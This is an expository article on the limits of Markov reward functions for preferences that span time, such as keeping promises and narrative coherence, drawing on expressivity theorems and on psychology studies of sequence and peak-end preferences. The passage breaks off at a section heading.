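# Reward functions for preferences that span time: keeping promises and narrative coherence

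## Why a promise does not fit a per-step reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error, guided by numerical scores. The environment is everything the agent deals with, such as a kitchen for a robot or a conversation for a chatbot. At each time step, a state describes how things stand in the environment. The agent chooses an action, and a new state follows. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A trajectory is the complete sequence of states and actions from one run of a policy, and the history is the part of the trajectory that has already happened.

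The agent's aim comes in through a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step. A cleaning robot might get +1 for each piece of litter it bins and −1 for each collision. The sum of these numbers over time is the return, and learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. Murphy (2024), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a sense of the scale: at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84. At γ = 0 nothing beyond the present step counts at all. Without discounting, the value of a trajectory ξ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T), where s stands for states and a for actions, is

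$$U(\xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)$$

The reward R at each step depends on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. Researchers call such a reward Markov. Some versions also let it depend on the next state, which changes little here. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, a family of methods that work out the best action in each state from the values of the states that can follow it. In their account, much of the history of rewards has to do with this convenience and little with the range of goals that rewards can express.

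Some preferences are about how events at different times relate. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) gives the example of a meal where one person wants dessert after the main course and another wants it first. Eating the dessert is the same act in both cases, and only what came before it differs.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that without "careful feature engineering", reward functions cannot easily express the desire to keep a promise or the value of narrative coherence, meaning that the later events of a story fit and complete the earlier ones. Feature engineering means deciding by hand what the state description should record, so a designer who records the right things may avoid the problem. Tan and colleagues credit *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (2018), by Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz,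 with the underlying point that a sum of per-step rewards works only if the state contains everything in the past that matters.

### A promise in two steps

Suppose a friend is moving house on Saturday. At step 1, a few days earlier, the agent either promises to help or says nothing. Both choices lead to the same state at step 2, Saturday morning with the van outside. The agent then either helps, with an effort penalty of 1, or rests, with no penalty. The designer wants helping to score higher than resting if the agent promised, and lower if it didn't.

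Let *p* and *q* be the rewards at step 1 for promising and for saying nothing, and let *h* and *r* be the rewards on Saturday for helping and for resting. The first demand is that

*p* + *h* > *p* + *r*, which means *h* > *r*.

The second is that

*q* + *r* > *q* + *h*, which means *r* > *h*.

No values of *h* and *r* satisfy both conditions. The step-1 rewards cancel, so rewarding or penalizing the agent for promising doesn't help. Discounting multiplies *h* and *r* by the same factor, which preserves their order. If the reward counts only effort (*h* = −1, *r* = 0), the agent rests every Saturday, whether or not it promised to help. If the designer adds a bonus of 2 for helping, the agent helps every Saturday, even when nobody expects it.

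A policy that depends only on the current state has the same defect as the reward. It must act the same way on both Saturdays, because the current state is the same on both. Even a reward that scored the whole trajectory perfectly would not make such a policy behave correctly.

We can now add one bit to the state, a flag called "promised" that starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the agent makes the promise. Saturday then becomes two states, one for each value of the flag. Helping gives a reward of −1 in both. Resting gives a reward of 0 if the flag is 0 and −5 if it is 1.

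| Step 1 | Step 2 | Return without the flag | Return with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Help | −1 | −1 |
| Promise | Rest | 0 | −5 |
| Say nothing | Help | −1 | −1 |
| Say nothing | Rest | 0 | 0 |

After a promise, the agent does better by keeping it, which earns −1, than by breaking it, which earns −5. If it made no promise, it does better by not acting, which earns 0, than by doing the same act for −1. The reward now meets both demands, and because the objective is still a sum of per-step rewards, every standard algorithm applies. This repair is called state augmentation. It adds a record of relevant past events to the state so that a per-step reward can depend on them.

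Any penalty above 1 would do here, but when helping takes an effort of 6, the agent will rest and accept the penalty of 5. Discounting also shrinks a penalty that comes later than the effort. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 5 that arrives 161 steps later weighs less than the effort of 1 that the agent avoids today. In the table, the best of the four trajectories is to say nothing and rest, so an agent with a free choice at step 1 would learn never to promise anything. A designer who wants the agent to make promises as well as keep them has to reward making them. With a reward of 2 for promising, promise-and-help returns 1, promise-and-rest returns −3, and saying nothing and resting still returns 0.

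### Is the problem only a bad description of the state?

A defender of per-step rewards can fairly object that the example is unfair because the two Saturdays are not really the same. The friend remembers the promise, and a description of the world that omits this memory is a poor one. The theory supports this objection. Murphy notes that we lose no generality by assuming a Markov environment, since we can always expand the state to include the entire past.

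One version of the reply is to base the reward on the friend's mood rather than on promises. If resting makes the friend angry only after a promise, an agent that avoids angering people will usually keep its word. But it will have no reason to keep a promise to someone who has forgotten it or will never find out it was broken. If the promise itself matters, the record has to include the promise.

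In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove considered a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it. They observed that one can add state variables to track the requests, but that finding a good way to do so in general takes "considerable cleverness", especially if the enlarged set of states is to stay small. Listing a reward for every possible history is not an alternative, since there are infinitely many.

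Their variants of the coffee task show the limits of a single flag. A rule that rewards any delivery after any earlier request will keep rewarding coffee after a single order, so something has to clear the flag when the first cup arrives. If the coffee must come within *k* steps, the state needs a counter instead of a single bit. The same applies to promises. Ten promises, each with one flag, give 1,024 combinations for every physical state. If each also has a deadline up to 30 days away, there are about 820 trillion. A list of ten small numbers is easy to store, but a method that learns a separate value for each state cannot visit them all in practice.

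Kasenberg and colleagues raise a different objection to "add it to the state", which is that somebody has to know what to add. They consider agents that learn social and moral norms by watching people, and find none of the three options fully satisfactory. First, the designers could foresee every morally relevant fact about the past, but knowing which facts a norm depends on is nearly the same as knowing the norm, so the agent would have little left to learn. Second, the state could hold everything that might ever matter. The only way to guarantee this in advance is to include the whole trajectory, but then the agent is never in the same state twice. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) had already concluded that such an agent could not carry over what it learned in one state to another. Third, a mechanism could enlarge the state as new norms come along.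 Kasenberg and colleagues favour this option, and their own method, which infers norms as formulas in temporal logic, works this way.

The first option looks much better for promises than for norms in general. We already know from ordinary life that promises matter and most of what a record of them should contain: who promised what to whom, by when, and whether anyone has since called it off. The objection to storing the whole past has also weakened. It is decisive against a method that keeps a table of states, but a neural network can respond sensibly to a new history if it resembles earlier ones. Language models do this routinely, with the text so far as their input. Kasenberg and colleagues mentioned that a network's internal memory might hold the relevant past, but they doubted that anyone could inspect it well enough for ethical uses.

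### Why a story needs more than flags

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, gives an exact criterion for how much of the past a state must keep. Two histories can share one memory value if they meet three conditions:

- they end in the same physical state;
- the decision maker is indifferent between them whatever common plan follows;
- they remain equivalent after every further step that both might take.

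Under certain axioms about preferences, grouping histories in this way gives the smallest memory that still allows step-by-step evaluation. Haskell studies consumption over a fixed number of periods, but the idea also applies to promises. In the moving example, thousands of different weeks may lead up to Saturday, and the designer needs only one bit of memory to separate those with a promise from those without.

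The same test applies to a novel. Suppose two openings are identical except that in one of them an aunt locks a drawer. If nobody ever goes back to the drawer, the two may do equally well. If the nephew breaks it open in chapter thirty, only one of them has prepared the reader. Because that continuation works better after one opening than the other, the two cannot share a memory value. The same goes for a limp, a lie about a train ticket, or a character's habit of never finishing a sentence, because a later chapter can make almost any detail matter. Few histories can therefore share a memory value, and the smallest sufficient memory is close to the full text.

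For open-ended fiction, a designer can't write a short list of flags before the story exists, because a detail's relevance depends partly on what the author later does with it. A game with thirty possible plot events is much easier, since its designer can name all thirty beforehand. Storing the full text settles only what the reward may depend on. The designer still has to specify the reward for every combination of story so far and next sentence.

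### Expressing, writing down and learning

Complaints about per-step rewards for preferences that span time involve at least three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a reward of a given form can express the preference, whether a person can write that reward down, and whether an agent can learn to satisfy it. Abel and Ho treat expressive power as just one of the things to ask about a way of representing goals, along with design and computational efficiency.

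Whether a per-step reward can express a preference over time depends almost entirely on what the state includes. With the bare Saturday state, no reward works. With the full history in the state, it is always possible for tasks of fixed length to give zero reward until the last step, then give the value of the whole trajectory at once. Theorems by Abel and others establish which preferences a per-step reward can express when the state is fixed. Rewarding only the last step, however, requires a formula for the value of the whole trajectory. That formula takes one line for the promise, but nobody has one for the novel, so people turn to compact notations for rules about time, such as temporal logic and reward machines, or try to learn the function from human judgements. Tan and colleagues warn that a learned function free to score whole sequences in any way can fit whatever behaviour it has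 to explain.

Learning can fail even where the other two questions have easy answers. A simulation by Kasenberg and colleagues illustrates this, though they drew a somewhat different conclusion from it. A care robot should give care if and only if the patient's most recent signal was consent. At each step the patient gives consent with probability 0.1 and withdraws it with probability 0.1, so most steps have no signal. The state records any signal at the current step and whether the robot gave care at the previous step. A demonstrator that followed the rule produced 30 trajectories of 30 steps each. A second agent used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from this behaviour, then acted on it. In each of 500 trials, this agent took the wrong action in between 30% and 70% of the steps, about what one would expect from an agent that ignored the patient.

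The failure more likely comes from the form of reward available to the learner than from missing history, which is the explanation Kasenberg and colleagues give. The reward had one feature per state and none for actions. In this environment the robot's action does not affect the patient's next signal, so a reward on states alone favours the same action everywhere. The learner could only conclude that the robot should always give care, that it should never do so, or that the choice makes no difference. Kasenberg and colleagues blame missing history because the state does not contain the patient's last signal. But the state does contain the robot's own last action, which gives the same information if the robot has behaved correctly so far. The policy "obey a signal if there is one, otherwise repeat the last action" therefore follows the rule using only the current state, and a per-step reward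 of 1 for doing so makes it the best policy.

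## Which preferences a per-step reward can express

The care robot's rule had a suitable per-step reward, though not one that the simulated learner could represent. Many researchers expect that goals in general have one too. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. This is called the reward hypothesis. As with the promise, whether it is true depends mostly on how much of the past is allowed to affect that number.

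### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagined a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants and has to convey it to a learner, Bob, through rewards alone. Her task can take three forms:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Alice sorts the policies into good and bad.
- **An ordering of policies.** She ranks them, and may leave some pairs unranked.
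- **An ordering of trajectories.** She ranks possible courses of events of a fixed length, and again may leave some pairs unranked.

The policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state. A reward expresses an ordering if the returns follow the order Alice wants. It expresses a set of acceptable policies if all the acceptable policies share the highest expected return from the start state and every other policy has a lower one.

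They prove (Theorem 4.1) that, for each of the three forms, there is a task in some environment that no Markov reward expresses. Abel and Ho informally restate this as though every environment had such a task, which is too strong. In an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses any set of acceptable policies.

Two states are enough for trouble. Call them left and right, with actions 1 and 2 available in each, and suppose that either action takes the agent to the other state. Policy 12 takes action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right, and so on for 11, 21 and 22. If the agent starts on the left, and *l* and *r* are the rewards in the two states, the return of policy *ij* is

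$$V_{ij} = \frac{l_i + \gamma r_j}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Alice accepts policies 11, 12 and 21 but not 22. For 11 and 12 to be equally good, *r*₁ must equal *r*₂, and for 11 and 21 to be equally good, *l*₁ must equal *l*₂. But then the reward is the same whatever the agent does, so 22 is optimal too.

Alice can avoid this problem by letting the good policies differ in return, as long as each has a higher return than the bad one. She can then give action 2 a lower reward than action 1 in both states. This fails if she accepts only 12 and 21, which use each action in exactly one state. The returns of 12 and 21 add up to the same total as those of 11 and 22, because each pair uses each of the four rewards once. So 12 and 21 can't both have higher returns than 11 and 22.

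The moving-house example has this structure. Promising and helping is acceptable, and so is saying nothing and resting. The unacceptable policies pair the same four rewards differently.

Alice may need only one good policy rather than a whole set, and Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal by rewarding the actions it would take. She could reward promising on Wednesday and helping on Saturday, and a perfectly trained agent would do both. But a half-trained agent that forgot to promise would still earn the reward for turning up uninvited. Skalse and Abate prefer to define tasks as orderings of policies for a related reason: in complex environments training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the flawed ones correctly.

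For small environments, Alice can check whether her task is expressible. Abel and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Given a set of acceptable policies, it computes how often each one visits each state, with later visits discounted. It does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then uses linear programming to look for rewards that make all the acceptable policies equally good and all these neighbours worse. If such rewards exist, the algorithm returns them, and otherwise it reports that there are none.

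They ran this test on random sets of policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. The test is of limited help for preferences over time because Alice has to supply the list of acceptable policies herself, though for the promise she can write it down in a minute.

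### When the past reverses a ranking

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, looked for the exact conditions under which a Markov reward exists. They start from preferences over histories, and over gambles whose outcomes are histories. Four of their five conditions are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern for rational choice under uncertainty:

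- **Completeness.** Of any two gambles, one is preferred or the two are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that satisfy these four axioms can be represented by a utility function *u*, with one gamble preferred to another when its expected utility is higher. None of the axioms concerns time or restricts the score that *u* can give to any history.

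Time comes in with the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let *t* be a single step, consisting of an observation and an action, and let *t·A* be the course of events that begins with *t* and continues as *A*. The axiom is that each step *t* has a number γ(*t*) between 0 and 1 such that, for all *A* and *B*,

$$p\,(t\cdot A) + (1-p)\,B \;\sim\; p\,(t\cdot B) + (1-p)\,A, \qquad\text{where } p = \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}$$

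Here *p* is a probability and ~ means "equally good". In terms of utility, this comes to

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

So putting the same step in front of two continuations can shrink or close the gap between them, but it can't reverse which one is preferred. Bowling and colleagues proved that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if it can be represented by *u*(*t·h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*), where *r* is a Markov reward and γ is a discount that may vary from step to step.

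The promise breaks the fifth axiom. Let *P* be the step of promising and *N* the step of saying nothing, and let *H* and *R* be a Saturday of helping and one of resting. The designer's two demands become

$$\gamma(P)\,[u(H)-u(R)] > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma(N)\,[u(H)-u(R)] < 0$$

Since γ is never negative, the bracket would have to be positive and negative at once.

When γ = 1, the axiom implies that the following two gambles are equally good. The first is a fair coin toss between "promise, then help" and "rest, with no promise made". The second is a fair coin toss between "promise, then rest" and "help, with no promise made". Anyone who cares about promises will prefer the first gamble, because any promise made in it is kept, while any promise made in the second is broken.

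Such a person can satisfy all four classical axioms, so standard decision theory gives no reason to call the preference irrational. Bowling and colleagues trace the two-state example, with acceptable policies 12 and 21, to the same axiom. They set aside another of the 2021 counterexamples because its policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so nothing that happens distinguishes them.

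Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had reached almost the same result from a simpler axiom, memorylessness, which says that the trajectory leading to a state must not affect how the agent ranks what could follow from that state. Together with the classical axioms, memorylessness gives each step a reward and a positive multiplier that scales everything that comes later. A plain sum, with every multiplier equal to 1, requires a stronger axiom called additivity.

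A positive multiplier can raise the stakes on Saturday, as a promise does, but it can't make the agent prefer helping to resting. Suppose that helping has a reward of −1, resting has a reward of 0, and promising has a multiplier of 3. After the promise, helping counts as −3 and resting still counts as 0, so the agent prefers resting even more strongly. A multiplier of −1 would make the agent help, but it would also reverse every other preference about Saturday, which presumably nobody wants. An agent that normally avoids dropping the friend's crockery would try to drop it. Memorylessness rules out negative multipliers.

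Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend the axiom by arguing that if the present state contains everything needed to predict the future, it should contain everything needed to compare futures. The promise example suggests that this doesn't follow. What anyone said on Wednesday doesn't affect whether the van starts or how heavy the sofa is, so the bare Saturday state can be enough to predict what each action will do without being enough to judge which action is right. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh themselves suggest adding information about the past to the state when a goal isn't memoryless.

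Designers rarely check these conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) notes that anyone who writes down a Markov reward accepts all five axioms, including completeness, which excludes any goal whose values cannot be compared.

### Objectives that never mention the past

The promise refers to an earlier event, so a memoryless reward can't handle it. Several objectives together can also require memory, even when each has a Markov reward on its own.

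Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of a procrastinator who chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so only the near future matters. Work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two returns gives:

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
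| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. But the next day the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again and ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table. To carry out the best plan, it has to remember that it has already played for a day.

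Pitis proved that the problem is general. Suppose the combined preference must satisfy the classical axioms, be indifferent between options whenever all the separate objectives are, and rank tomorrow's actions today as it will tomorrow. If the objectives may have different discount factors, no Markov combination meets these requirements except in trivial cases. A weighted sum is enough when the discount factors are equal. With language models in mind, Pitis extends the argument to policies that choose at random in proportion to how good the options are.

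The agent can fix this by keeping just one extra number per objective and multiplying it by that objective's discount factor at each step. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. With these weights, working from then on is worth 2.70 and playing for one more day is worth 2.68, so the agent goes to work.

Another drawback of this memory is that it binds the agent to the preferences of the first day forever. Pitis doubts that this is desirable over long periods and suggests resetting the weights occasionally or letting the old ones fade. People who make promises face a similar choice, since a promise is meant to bind a later self, though seldom without limit.

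Skalse and Abate studied three further classes of task and found that Markov rewards fail for most of each class.

A single reward function can replace several only if the goal is to maximize a weighted sum of them. It can't express "maximize whichever total is lowest", because the right choice then depends on which total is currently lowest. Except in degenerate cases, it also can't express "reach a set level on one measure, then maximize the other". Bowling and colleagues would say that goals with such constraints violate independence and continuity, so it is debatable whether the problem lies with rewards or with the goals.

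Attitudes to risk are hard to express with a per-step reward because a gamble may be worth taking for an agent that has already won a lot but not for one that hasn't. Skalse and Abate proved, for discount factors of at least 0.5, that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, the returns under one are a rescaled and shifted version of the returns under the other. A designer therefore can't build in the usual forms of risk aversion by adjusting the per-step rewards.

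Finally, some tasks concern what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". A designer can work out a suitable reward for any one environment, but no single reward works in all environments. "Promise only what you can deliver" is a rule of this type.

Other ways of stating objectives also have gaps. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 of them, checking for each pair whether one can express every policy ordering that the other can. They concluded that none is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimize. Reward machines (small automata that track events and issue rewards) and linear temporal logic (LTL, a formal language for statements about sequences) can each express orderings that the other can't.

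An LTL formula is either true or false of a trajectory. It can separate kept promises from broken ones, but where outcomes are certain it can't also rank promises kept on time above those kept late. A reward machine can do both, but with ordinary discounting its returns change only slightly when the policy changes slightly. It therefore can't reproduce the scores given by the LTL formula "never break a promise". Over an endless series of promises, a flawless agent scores 1 under that formula, while an agent that breaks one promise in a million scores 0 because it is bound to break one eventually.

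Subramani and colleagues considered only policies that depend on the current state. This limits what their results show about promises, because such a policy acts the same way on both Saturdays unless the state records the promise.

### The whole history as the state

All these limits on Markov rewards assume that the state is fixed in advance. A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the designer should make the state the entire history. Different pasts are then different states, so memorylessness, which only compares futures from the same state, no longer rules out any preferences.

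Bowling and colleagues give the construction. If *u* is the utility of a history, the reward for adding step *t* to history *h* is

$$r(t;h) = u(h\cdot t) - u(h)$$

The reward for each step is the change in utility it causes. When we add up these rewards, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the complete trajectory minus that of the empty history, which we can set to 0.

In the promise example, the four complete trajectories could have utilities of 1 (promise and help), −3 (promise and rest), 0 (say nothing and rest) and −1 (say nothing and help). The designer has ranked only complete trajectories, so she can choose any values for the unfinished ones. If she values having promised at 2, the agent gets 2 for promising and then −1 for helping or −5 for resting, the same rewards as in the version with a flag and a bonus. If she values it at 0, the agent gets nothing for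 promising and the full 1 or −3 on Saturday.

The reply is right about what a reward can express. Any ranking of finitely many trajectories can be represented by numbers if it has no cycles, and when chance is involved, the four classical axioms are enough to guarantee such numbers. The reply even covers ordinary risk aversion. Skalse and Abate concede that their result on risk can fail in a tree-shaped environment, where different paths never meet again, and using the history as the state turns every environment into a tree. They object that the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to construct the reward. This objection is weaker here, because a reward function with access to the history can compute the winnings so far.

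Some goals can't be expressed even by a score for single trajectories. Subramani and colleagues give the example of wanting a certain trajectory to occur with at least some minimum probability, and not caring how far the probability exceeds it. Someone might want an agent to keep its word at least half the time, and not care how much more often it does. Such a goal depends on how likely the possible trajectories are, and one history doesn't contain that information.

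The more serious problem with a history-based reward is the number of histories it must cover. An agent with four possible observations and three actions has 12 possible steps, and therefore about 62 billion possible histories of ten steps. Adding a flag for the promise only doubles the number of states. Pitis makes the same comparison for the procrastinator, where the number of histories grows exponentially with their length but the repair adds only one number per objective. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent or observer with limited memory may not be able to compute the history-based reward.

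Learning also becomes harder. Suppose ten irrelevant events, such as rain or the neighbour's dog barking, may or may not happen between Wednesday and Saturday. A method that keeps a separate value for each history must learn 1,024 times that it should help after a promise. Abel and colleagues cite the growing number of histories as a reason to doubt that history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning in general. For the same reason, the construction is best seen as a proof that a suitable reward exists rather than a practical way to make one.

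### Why this matters for language models

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its input can include all the text so far. In a conversation that fits into this input, the transcript can serve as the state. If the model promised in its second message to list its sources at the end, the state before the final message includes that promise, so the reward for the final message can depend on whether the model kept it. The theorems about Markov rewards therefore do not rule out rewarding the model for keeping its word within such a conversation. The remaining difficulties concern specification, memory and learning.

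Someone still has to write a rule or train a model to turn transcripts into numbers. That rule or model may need facts from outside the transcript. If an assistant promises to send a file and then writes that it has done so, you can't tell from the text whether the file arrived. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting the designer observe more than the agent does and compute the reward from those observations.

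The transcript is also a complete history only if nothing has dropped out of it. If the promise was made in last week's conversation, or in an early part of the text that no longer fits into the input, a past with the promise and a past without it can lead to the same visible text. As in the bare Saturday example, no reward or policy based only on that text can distinguish them. Saved notes or a record of open promises can restore the difference if they include the promise.

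Long transcripts almost never repeat, so a model has to generalize from similar ones. It may learn to keep promises that fall due three lines later but not those that fall due two hundred pages later, and the expressivity theorems don't determine whether this will happen. Scores also depend on how much of the text the grader reads. A grader who sees only the latest exchange when scoring each reply gives the same score to a kept promise and an unrequested favour, however much of the conversation the model can see.

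## How people value the order of events in an experience and in a life

Narrative coherence is harder to define than promise-keeping, which ties one act to one earlier act. People value coherence in stories, and perhaps in their own lives, but they also like things to get better over time and to end well. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish these preferences, even though they require very different reward functions.

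### Independence across time

Economists usually assume that the value of a sequence of outcomes is a weighted sum of the values of its parts. For a sequence X = (x₁, …, xₙ),

$$V(X) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t\,u(x_t)$$

where *u* gives the value of an outcome and *w*ₜ is the weight of period *t*. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, trace the formula to the economists Paul Samuelson and Tjalling Koopmans. If the weights shrink by a constant factor from each period to the next, it is the discounted return of reinforcement learning.

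The formula implies independence across time, also called separability, which means that an outcome two sequences share can't affect which of them is better. Someone deciding whether to have fish on Monday and soup on Tuesday, or the other way round, can ignore Wednesday's meal if it will be the same either way. The memorylessness axiom for Markov rewards is similar but applies only to a shared past, while independence applies to shared events at any time.

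Most applications also assume impatience, meaning that earlier periods have larger weights. An impatient person should arrange a fixed set of events from best to worst. Loewenstein and Prelec point out that such a person should also prefer a falling standard of living to a rising one, provided both contain the same outcomes.

### Dinners, aunts and lobster

Loewenstein and Prelec asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about dinner at a fancy French restaurant. Of the 86% who preferred it to dinner at a local Greek restaurant, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when they were offered both dinners, one in each month, 57% put the French dinner second. Wanting the French dinner sooner implies that the earlier month has more weight, while putting it second implies the opposite. The same thing happened when dinner at home replaced the Greek dinner. Since most people eat at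 home on most nights anyway, the two questions then offer practically the same choice, and differ only in that the second one's wording draws attention to the sequence.

The order people prefer also depends on how far apart the events are. In another survey, 48 visitors to a Chicago science museum had to schedule one weekend with friends and one with an irritating aunt who cooks badly. When the weekends were consecutive, 90% put the aunt first, but only 52% did when the visits were 26 weeks apart.

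These answers are hard to explain with any fixed set of weights, but they don't test independence directly. A question about five Saturday nights does. Asked to place one French dinner among four dinners at home, 88% of 51 museum visitors preferred the third Saturday to the first. When both plans included a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday, 51% preferred the French dinner on the first. Under independence, the lobster should make no difference because it is in both plans. Yet at least 39% of the visitors must have switched, apparently because they wanted to spread the good dinners out.

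### A formula for improvement and spread

Loewenstein and Prelec's model adds two terms to the plain sum. Both use the gap between an even share of the total and what the person has received by period *t*:

$$d_t = \frac{t}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i-\sum_{i=1}^{t}u_i$$

When *d*ₜ is positive, the person has had less than an even share so far, so better things lie ahead. The value of the sequence is

$$V = \sum_t u_t + \beta\sum_t d_t + \sigma\sum_t |d_t|$$

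A positive β is a liking for improvement. A negative σ is a dislike of unevenness in either direction.

A person might have five weekends with values 1, 0, 1, 0 and 2, where 0 is boring, 1 is moderately enjoyable and 2 is very enjoyable. The total is 4, so an even share is 0.8 per weekend. After each weekend, the gap *d* is the even share so far minus the value the person has had so far. This gives *d*₁ = 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and *d*₂ = 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. The remaining gaps are 0.4, 1.2 and 0. All five gaps add up to 2.0, and their absolute values to 2.4.

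In the main study, 52 museum visitors rated all 30 orderings of these five weekends from 1 to 10. The average estimates were β = 0.28 and σ = −0.13, which give this sequence a value of 4 + 0.56 − 0.31 = 4.25. The same calculation for three other orderings gives:

| Weekends | Sum of gaps | Sum of absolute gaps | Value in the model | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.75 | 6.11 |
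| 1, 0, 1, 0, 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.25 | 7.32 |
| 2, 0, 1, 0, 1 | −2.0 | 2.4 | 3.13 | 5.13 |
| 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 | −5.0 | 5.0 | 1.95 | 3.32 |

A plain sum gives every ordering a 4. When Loewenstein and Prelec fitted their model to each person separately, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.60 with the ratings. The standard discounting formula had a correlation of 0.38 if later weekends could count for more, and 0.08 if they couldn't. The model still underrates 1, 0, 1, 0, 2, the visitors' favourite. It also overrates sequences with two boring weekends in a row, so people may care about neighbouring weekends in a way the model doesn't capture.

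Most visitors preferred improvement over time (β was positive for 77% of them). The β term is equivalent to weighting each weekend by its date, with weights of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so a per-step reward can express this preference if the state includes the date. Only the σ term violates independence. If the designer knows the total in advance, adding the running total to the state is enough to fix this.

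The average visitor's σ is too small to explain the switch in the lobster example. If dinner at home, a French dinner and a lobster dinner have values of 0, 1 and 2, the model predicts a switch only when −σ is more than about 1.7 times β. In the average estimates, −σ is less than half of β. So the model can explain the switch only in people who care unusually strongly about spreading, or who cared more about it for dinners than for weekends. A second study, with 57 visitors, tested independence by changing a weekend that several sequences had in common. The rankings shifted in the direction the model predicts in 29 of 36 comparisons.

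The model represents each weekend only by how enjoyable it is. Loewenstein and Prelec show that, for a fixed set of events, the best order for the second month never depends on the order chosen for the first. Consider someone who likes to return dinner invitations in the order they received them. If Anna invited them before Ben did, they want to have Anna round before Ben, and if Ben invited them first, they want the reverse. No values of β and σ produce this preference, because it depends on which earlier invitation each dinner returns.

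### Peaks and endings

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues studied how people judge an experience once it is over. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (2025) describes their best-known experiment. In one trial, participants held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most people still found painful, though less so. When asked which trial to repeat, most chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter trial and more.

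Kahneman explains this with the peak-end rule, which holds that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last, and largely ignore how long it lasted. *From Experience to Memory* (2019) describes an experiment in which participants watched short film clips and moved a slider to show how they felt from moment to moment. A weighted average of the peak and the end best predicted their overall ratings afterwards. The clips had no plot, so their endings could not have resolved anything earlier.

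As an objective, the peak-end rule needs little memory, because the agent only has to track the most intense moment so far and the reward can come at the end. But an agent looking after a patient would be rewarded for adding 30 seconds of milder pain at the end.

The peak-end rule has replicated well on average. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and overall judgements. Duration had essentially no effect, and the trend across the experience mattered less than the peak and the end. However, the average of all the moments predicted overall judgements about as well as peak-end scores did.

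When the average can be separated from the peak and end, it often better predicts how people remember an experience. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Average happiness was the best predictor of recalled happiness for holidays of 2 to 16 days. The same was true for whole days in three national samples, where people largely ignored the end. Meals showed minimal peak or end effects. *From Experience to Memory* found that averages were also better predictors for complex, varied experiences. *Mental effort and discomfort* found that the average, the peak and the end each explained part of the discomfort people remembered from a demanding mental task.

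The peak-end rule is best supported for short, intense episodes such as a painful medical procedure, so it is a weak basis for claims about novels or years of someone's life.

### Lives that end well or badly

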